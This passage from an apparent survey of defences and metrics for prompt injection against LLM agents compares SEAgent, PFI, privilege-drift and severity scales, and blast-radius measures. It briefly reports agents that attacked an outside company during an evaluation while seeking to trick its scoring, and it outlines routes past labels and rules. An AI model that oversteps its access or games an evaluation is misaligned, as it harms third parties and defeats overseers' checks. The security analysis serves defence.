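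OpenAI's o1 model drafted SEAgent's tool labels, and human reviewers corrected them. On InjecAgent's 80 tools, o1 and the reviewers agreed closely overall, but less so on sensitivity. For example, the reviewers labelled a tool for opening web addresses as executing something of moderate sensitivity, while o1 labelled it as a read of low sensitivity. The difference matters because an address can carry private text out, as the tests of Gemini's browser showed. With the reviewers' label, SEAgent blocks the tool after the agent has read a stranger's email, but with o1's label none of the four rules applies.

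Correcting a false alarm can also create a security gap. SEAgent's two false alarms on API-Bank both came from tasks that consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in real use. That would stop these alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use it to reach the health-data and booking tools.

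Kim and colleagues wrote their policies by hand too, after inspecting all 75 tools in their tests. They trusted the user's private files, the company's email addresses, a few news sites and every website ending in .gov or .edu. Trusting every .edu site is generous, because universities host pages by thousands of students. They chose some of the trusted sources to balance trusted and untrusted data in the tests.

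Neither team reports attacks designed to defeat its own system, though Ji and colleagues found weak points in two other designs, CaMeL and IsolateGPT. Rewording the planted text, the usual way to get past a filter, should achieve little here because it changes neither a tool's label nor a placeholder. An attacker who knew the system would more likely look for a wrongly labelled tool or a path that no rule covers, and with PFI the obvious target is the person reading the alert.

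### Escalation without an injected instruction

SEAgent also rests on the assumption that an agent escalates only when an adversary's text prompts it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a counterexample. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. They were looking for ways to trick the evaluation's scoring system, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), and nobody had planted an instruction to attack the company. No outsider gained anything, so this counts as escalation only under Ji and colleagues' formula, which includes any action the task didn't require. Their four rules all start from untrusted text, an untrusted agent or private data. An agent that breaks in on its own initiative may have touched none of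 these, in which case SEAgent would allow the call. PFI has the same gap, because its trusted agent can use every tool without an alert when no placeholder is involved.

### The case for fixed boundaries, and what they cost

Bhattarai and Vu argue for designs of this kind in general. Training a model to resist planted instructions, or adding a second model to screen for them, only lowers the success rate of attacks. Blocking 95 per cent of attacks is inadequate if one success is enough to steal a password. Code outside the model can check an action against a fixed list and a set of labels, and the wording of a planted instruction cannot change that check.

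The guarantee covers only calls that pass through the check, and only actions that someone has thought to forbid. Bhattarai and Vu accept that an agent allowed to send email can still send a harmful message. The code may be deterministic, but in SEAgent's tests it relied on labels that came partly from a language model, and PFI often leaves the final decision to a hurried user.

The main objection is that good rules are hard to write and strict ones block legitimate requests. Bhattarai and Vu concede that no procedure can decide in general whether a sequence of actions is safe. They answer that every useful agent has limits anyway, and that limits written down in advance are better than limits the model has to guess. They would start with strict rules and add explicit, logged exceptions. This is convincing for an agent that pays invoices, because a company can list the permitted actions.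 It is less convincing for a personal assistant, whose owner can't predict which tools she will want to combine next week. SEAgent's rules would have refused her reasonable request to let her daughter in.

Bhattarai and Vu propose limits on what such protection should cost, though they have not tested a system of their own:

| Measure | Proposed limit | SEAgent | PFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks blocked | Under 5% | 0–5.1% | None by its own definition |
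| Loss of task success | Under 10% | About 5 points on average, with memory on | 15–20 points |
| Time to check a call | Under 50 ms | 3–6 ms | Not reported separately |

SEAgent comes close to meeting all three, but it was tested on tasks that rarely required the agent to act on text from strangers. An assistant that mainly answers email would trigger the rules far more often.

Labelling the tools is also a lot of work. The 12,230 tools that Zhao and colleagues found on public MCP servers would need more than 60,000 labels under SEAgent's scheme, and developers can change their tools at any time. Kim and colleagues would like tool developers to declare their own policies in a central store, where experts could review them, as happens with phone apps. Ji and colleagues hope that specially trained models will write both labels and rules. These models would have to rely on tool descriptions,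 which a dishonest developer can poison. Ji and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that all tools come from a trusted supplier, but an owner who connects public MCP servers can't assume that. Still, a person can read and correct labels before the agent runs, which isn't possible with decisions a model makes during an attack.

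## Measuring what the agent did after an injection

AgentDojo records each attack as a success or a failure, so an unwanted calendar entry can count the same as a confidential file sent to a stranger. Privilege-Escalation Distance (PED), even in its weighted version, measures only as far as the privileged action and doesn't grade the damage. Two studies from mid-2026 look at what happens after an injection. One compares how much authority an agent gains with and without the attacker's text, and the other grades the worst thing the agent did.

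### The Injection Amplification Factor

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, studied OpenClaw, a self-hosted system whose agents can run commands, edit files and control a browser. They define the Injection Amplification Factor (IAF) as

IAF = ΔPriv_injected / ΔPriv_benign

The denominator of the IAF is the change in the system's privilege when it carries out an ordinary request, and the numerator is the change when an attacker's text is added to the same request. An IAF above 1 means that the system gained more privilege with the injection than from the task alone.

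They score the privilege of a system in state S as

Priv(S) = α|C| + β log(|A| + 1)

C is the set of credentials the system can reach, such as keys and login tokens, and A is the set of actions it can execute. The logarithm makes each additional action count for less, because the first powerful action matters more than the twentieth. The weights α and β set the relative importance of credentials and actions, but Jamshidi and colleagues don't give values for them.

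Suppose both weights are 1, the logarithm is natural, and an agent starts with two credentials and three actions:

| State | Credentials | Actions | Priv | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | 3.386 | |
| After the ordinary task | 2 | 5 | 3.792 | 0.405 |
| After the injected task | 3 | 7 | 5.079 | 1.693 |

The IAF is 1.693 / 0.405, or about 4.2. If α were 3 instead of 1, the same events would give an IAF of about 9.1, so comparing two published factors requires knowing their weights.

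The IAF is undefined when the ordinary task needs no new access, as when an agent summarises an email it can already read. The benign gain is then 0, so the formula divides by zero whether or not the injection leads the agent to a new credential. Very small benign gains also distort the IAF. An agent whose gain rises from 0.01 to 0.05 with the injection has an IAF of 5, while one whose gain rises from 1 to 3 has an IAF of only 3, although its extra gain is 50 times as large. Subtracting the benign gain from the injected gain would avoid both problems. The difference is 1.288 in the worked example, and it equals the injected gain when the benign gain is 0.

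Priv has a more basic limitation that subtraction doesn't fix, because it measures the agent's authority and not the outsider's. In the GitHub attack, the agent had the same token and tools before and after it read the planted issue. Its privilege gain was 0 with or without the injection, yet a stranger could read the owner's salary. OpenClaw typically runs with all the privileges of the computer's user, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). An agent that has every privilege from the start would show no amplification, even though an injection could do the most damage there.

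### Privilege gains in OpenClaw

Jamshidi and colleagues ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. They added text from a fixed set of attack scenarios to ordinary requests, then repeated the attacks with defences such as policy checks and filters before execution. They report the mean privilege drift, which is the total change in privilege over a run, but no values for the IAF itself. Dividing the means gives a rough substitute:

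| Condition | Mean drift | 95% interval | Ratio to ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 0.02–0.04 | 1 |
| Injected | 0.21 | 0.19–0.23 | 7 |
| Injected, with defences | 0.09 | 0.08–0.10 | 3 |

The ratio of 7 is imprecise and could be anywhere from about 5 to 12, based on the ends of the intervals. The gain in the ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 0.04, larger than its mean, so many of those runs probably had a gain near zero, where the IAF has no useful value.

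The paper is also internally inconsistent. The means imply that the defences reduced drift by 0.12, but the abstract and another table give 0.02. The abstract gives 37, 35 and 31 per cent as the rates of "mitigation success" for GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, but in the results these are the shares of attacks that succeeded without defences. With defences, the shares fell to 28, 22 and 19 per cent.

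Attacks succeeded in 24 per cent of 800 trials with one agent, and in 86 per cent of trials with seven agents and a controller that executed anything any of them proposed. Requiring a majority to propose the same action lowered this to 48 per cent, but that is too high to fit the single-agent figure. If each of seven agents fails in 24 per cent of trials, an average of 1.68 agents fail per trial, so four or more can fail together in at most 1.68 / 4, or 42 per cent, of trials. Either the agents were more vulnerable in a group than alone, or one of the figures is wrong. The study is reasonable evidence that injections increased OpenClaw's privileges, but weak evidence of the size of the increase.

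### Grading the worst action from L0 to L6

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, grades the agent's actions instead of its permissions. The scale depends on whether the environment can undo an action, whether the action affects anyone besides the user, and whether it expands someone's privileges:

| Level | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | The agent refuses, or does only the user's task |
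| L1 | A control blocked the attempt | A defence has removed the tool |
| L2 | Reversible action affecting only the user | A private calendar event |
| L3 | Irreversible action affecting only the user | Deleting a file that has no backup |
| L4 | Effect on another party, an outside address or shared data | An email to an outsider |
| L5 | Expansion of privilege | Sharing a file, which gives someone lasting access |
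| L6 | Chain of harmful actions of rising severity | Sending data out, then deleting the sent message |

A program assigns the levels from the record of tool calls, using a table of each tool's effects. AgentDojo's office has 24 tools, 14 of which only read data and so always get L0. For the other ten, the program checks each completed action for expanded privileges, then for effects on others, then for reversibility. The run gets the level of its worst action, or L6 if there is a chain.

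The program also has to separate actions that serve the attacker from those the user requested, since the user may have asked the agent to email an outsider. It counts an action only if the arguments match the attacker's goal, for example by including the attacker's address or the name of a file the attacker wants deleted. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) scored 258 attack runs by the names of the tools, and 21.7 per cent appeared to succeed. When Shaw checked the arguments in the same records, the figure fell to 1.2 per cent. The first figure was higher because the users' own tasks often required the tools that the attacker wanted.

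Shaw also audited a test suite in which 39 of the 43 planted texts never reached the agent. On the L0 to L6 scale, a run in which the text never arrived would get L0, the same as a run in which the model read the text and refused. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) makes it easier to find out what stopped an attack, because it separates refusal by the model, partial delivery of the harmful content, interception by a control and full penetration.

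Grading every read as L0 fits poorly with the definition of a privileged action. The agent in the GitHub attack would have stayed at L0 while it read the private repositories, and reached L4 only when it opened the pull request. The content of a message also has no effect on the grade. Sending an outsider a greeting or a customer database is L4 in both cases, and sharing a lunch menu is L5.

### Three results behind a success rate

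Owiredu-Ashley tested the scale on 410 runs of AgentDojo's office tasks with five attack goals. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One defence, spotlighting, puts markers around outside text to help the model recognise it. The other, a tool filter, removes dangerous tools from the agent's menu and was available only for OpenAI's models, so the test of it used GPT-4o mini with a separate baseline. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, where "recorded success" is AgentDojo's own yes-or-no verdict:

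| Condition | Runs | L0 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | Recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50 | 15 | 4 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 48% |
| Spotlighting | 50 | 19 | 4 | 24 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| No defence (filter test) | 55 | 28 | 3 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Tool filter | 55 | 54 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Attacks against the tool filter had a recorded success rate of zero, but one still reached an outsider. The agent no longer had its email tool, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event. AgentDojo checked only for an email and recorded the run as a successful defence. Owiredu-Ashley calls this a leak, although the printed summary of the call shows only an event title and an address, with no private data. The call shows that the agent could still send information to an outsider, and a later attack could put something more valuable in the invitation.

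With spotlighting, the success rate fell from 48 to 40 per cent, but the number of runs at L5 or L6 rose from one to three. Four runs are too few to support Owiredu-Ashley's conclusion that the attacks spotlighting failed to stop became more dangerous. If the defence had no effect on these runs, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 62 per cent of the time.

Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 24 of 150 runs across all four models, or 16 per cent. Every success was against GPT-4o mini, while the other three models stayed at L0 throughout. This difference is not visible in the average, but it is as clear from each model's yes-or-no success rate as from the severity scale.

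The two methods differ more in the top row of the table. An attack can do harm even when it achieves only part of its goal. AgentDojo recorded 24 successes, but 35 runs had a harmful effect, so at least 11 harmful runs counted as failed attacks.

Owiredu-Ashley also had three models grade 188 of the runs from a plain description of the tool calls. GPT-5.5 chose exactly the same level as the program in 90 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 86 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 97 per cent. Agreement among the three models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Including the program raised it to 0.92.

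That agreement is mostly about the easy distinction between L0 and L4. By the program's grades, 94 of the 188 runs were L0 and 79 were L4, leaving only 15 at other levels and none at L1 or L2. All three judges graded each of the three L6 chains as L4, which Owiredu-Ashley calls a blind spot. The fault may instead be in the scale. L6 requires severity to rise from one action to the next, but in the paper's main example the agent sends data to an outsider (L4), then deletes the sent message (L3). A judge who applied the definition literally would also have graded that example L4.

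### Unsafe actions and blast radius

An agent can break a rule without achieving any attacker's goal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's Unsafe Action Rate (UAR) covers these cases too. For a set of test scenarios S, it is

UAR = (1/|S|) Σ_{s ∈ S} 1{violation(s)}

The term 1{violation(s)} is 1 if the agent carries out an action that breaks the policy in scenario s, and 0 otherwise. Partial violations count as full ones unless the tester specifies otherwise. Because S contains both ordinary tasks and attacks, the UAR depends on the proportion of each. Ten violations in 100 attacks give a UAR of 10 per cent, but adding 900 ordinary tasks without violations lowers it to 1 per cent. A developer should therefore report separate rates for ordinary tasks and attacks.

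Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest around 100 trials for each type of attack, and give the example of blocking a software update if the UAR rises by more than 2 percentage points for any type. With so few trials, that rule would often block updates because of chance variation. If the true rate stayed at 10 per cent, the rates measured in two sets of 100 trials would often differ by 4 points or more.

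Even before an attack has been tested, a company also needs to know how much damage it could do. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends assessing three things. The reachable surface is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to the agent. The effective blast radius is the harm that is still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can produce without an independent decision by someone or something else.

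OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits what the agent can send, but it doesn't undo a read of sensitive records or block other ways those records could leave. A company using such an agent should therefore limit both what the agent can read and what it can send. The guide also recommends judging an incident's severity by its blast radius and completed effect, but it gives no formula for either.

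The terms aren't standard. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision, a definition closer to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. It adds that a warning in the prompt does not reduce this radius, because the agent still has the same credentials and tools.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) turns blast radius into a formal limit. The operator gives each resource r a score between 0 and 1, blast(r), and gives each agent p a budget. The agent's maximum blast radius is

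BR_max(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

R(S(p)) is the set of resources that the agent's permissions cover, β_max(p) is its budget and β_consumed(p) is the amount already consumed. An agent that has consumed 0.2 of a budget of 0.5 can still use a resource with a score of 0.3 but not one with a score of 0.4. The paper proves that when one agent delegates to another under these rules, the second agent's maximum can't exceed the first's. The proof doesn't show that the scores are sensible, and an operator who gives the customer database a score of 0.1 will get little protection.

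### One support agent under every measure

Suppose a company has an agent that can read customers' emails, look up any of 50,000 customer records and send email to any address, all without approval. The company tests it on 800 ordinary tasks and 200 attacks, each of which tries to make the agent send another customer's record to an outsider.

The agent emails the record to the outsider in 10 of the attacks. In 2 more, it emails the outsider but leaves out the record. It also emails the wrong person in 4 of the ordinary tasks. The company's policy forbids all 16 emails.

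The company then changes the agent's permissions so that it can look up only the record of the customer whose email it is handling. Suppose it repeats the tests and the model behaves as before, so the agent sends the same 16 emails but none of them contains another customer's record. The measures change as follows:

| Measure | What it needs | Question it answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
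| PED | Design documents | Is there a route? | 3 | 3 |
| Reach and blast radius | Design documents and checks of the controls | How much could an attack affect? | 50,000 records, any address | 1 record per case, any address |
| Attack success rate | Attack runs and a test for success | How often does the attack work? | 5% | 0% |
| UAR | Attack runs, ordinary runs and a written policy | How often does the agent break the rules? | 1.6% | 1.6% |
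| IAF | Paired runs with a log of credentials and actions | How much privilege does the agent gain? | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| L0 to L6 | Records of attack runs, with labels for tools and goals | How bad was the result? | 12 runs at L4 | 12 runs at L4 |

Only the blast radius and the attack success rate show that the company has protected its other customers' records. PED stays at 3 because an outsider can still trigger an email from the company's account. The severity grades don't change either, since L4 covers any message to an outsider. The IAF has no value because the agent never acquires a new credential or action.

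The fall to 0 per cent applies to only one goal, and the agent can still send a fraudulent message in the company's name. The figure is based on a single attempt per attack, whereas *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also reports success within N attempts.

The company may want one figure that combines all this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows an approach from credit risk and estimates expected harm as

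EH ≈ PHA × SGH × BR

PHA is the probability of a harmful action, SGH is the severity of the harm and BR is the blast radius. The levels from L0 to L6 can't be used for SGH, because they only rank results and L4 isn't twice as bad as L2. The company would have to measure severity as a quantity, such as money or the number of records lost.

Even then, the expected loss depends on how far a successful attack goes. Before the company changed the permissions, 5 per cent of attacks worked. The expected loss per attempt is 0.05 records if each successful attack takes one record, and 2,500 records if it takes the whole database. If a test stops at the first stolen record, the company can't know which figure to use.
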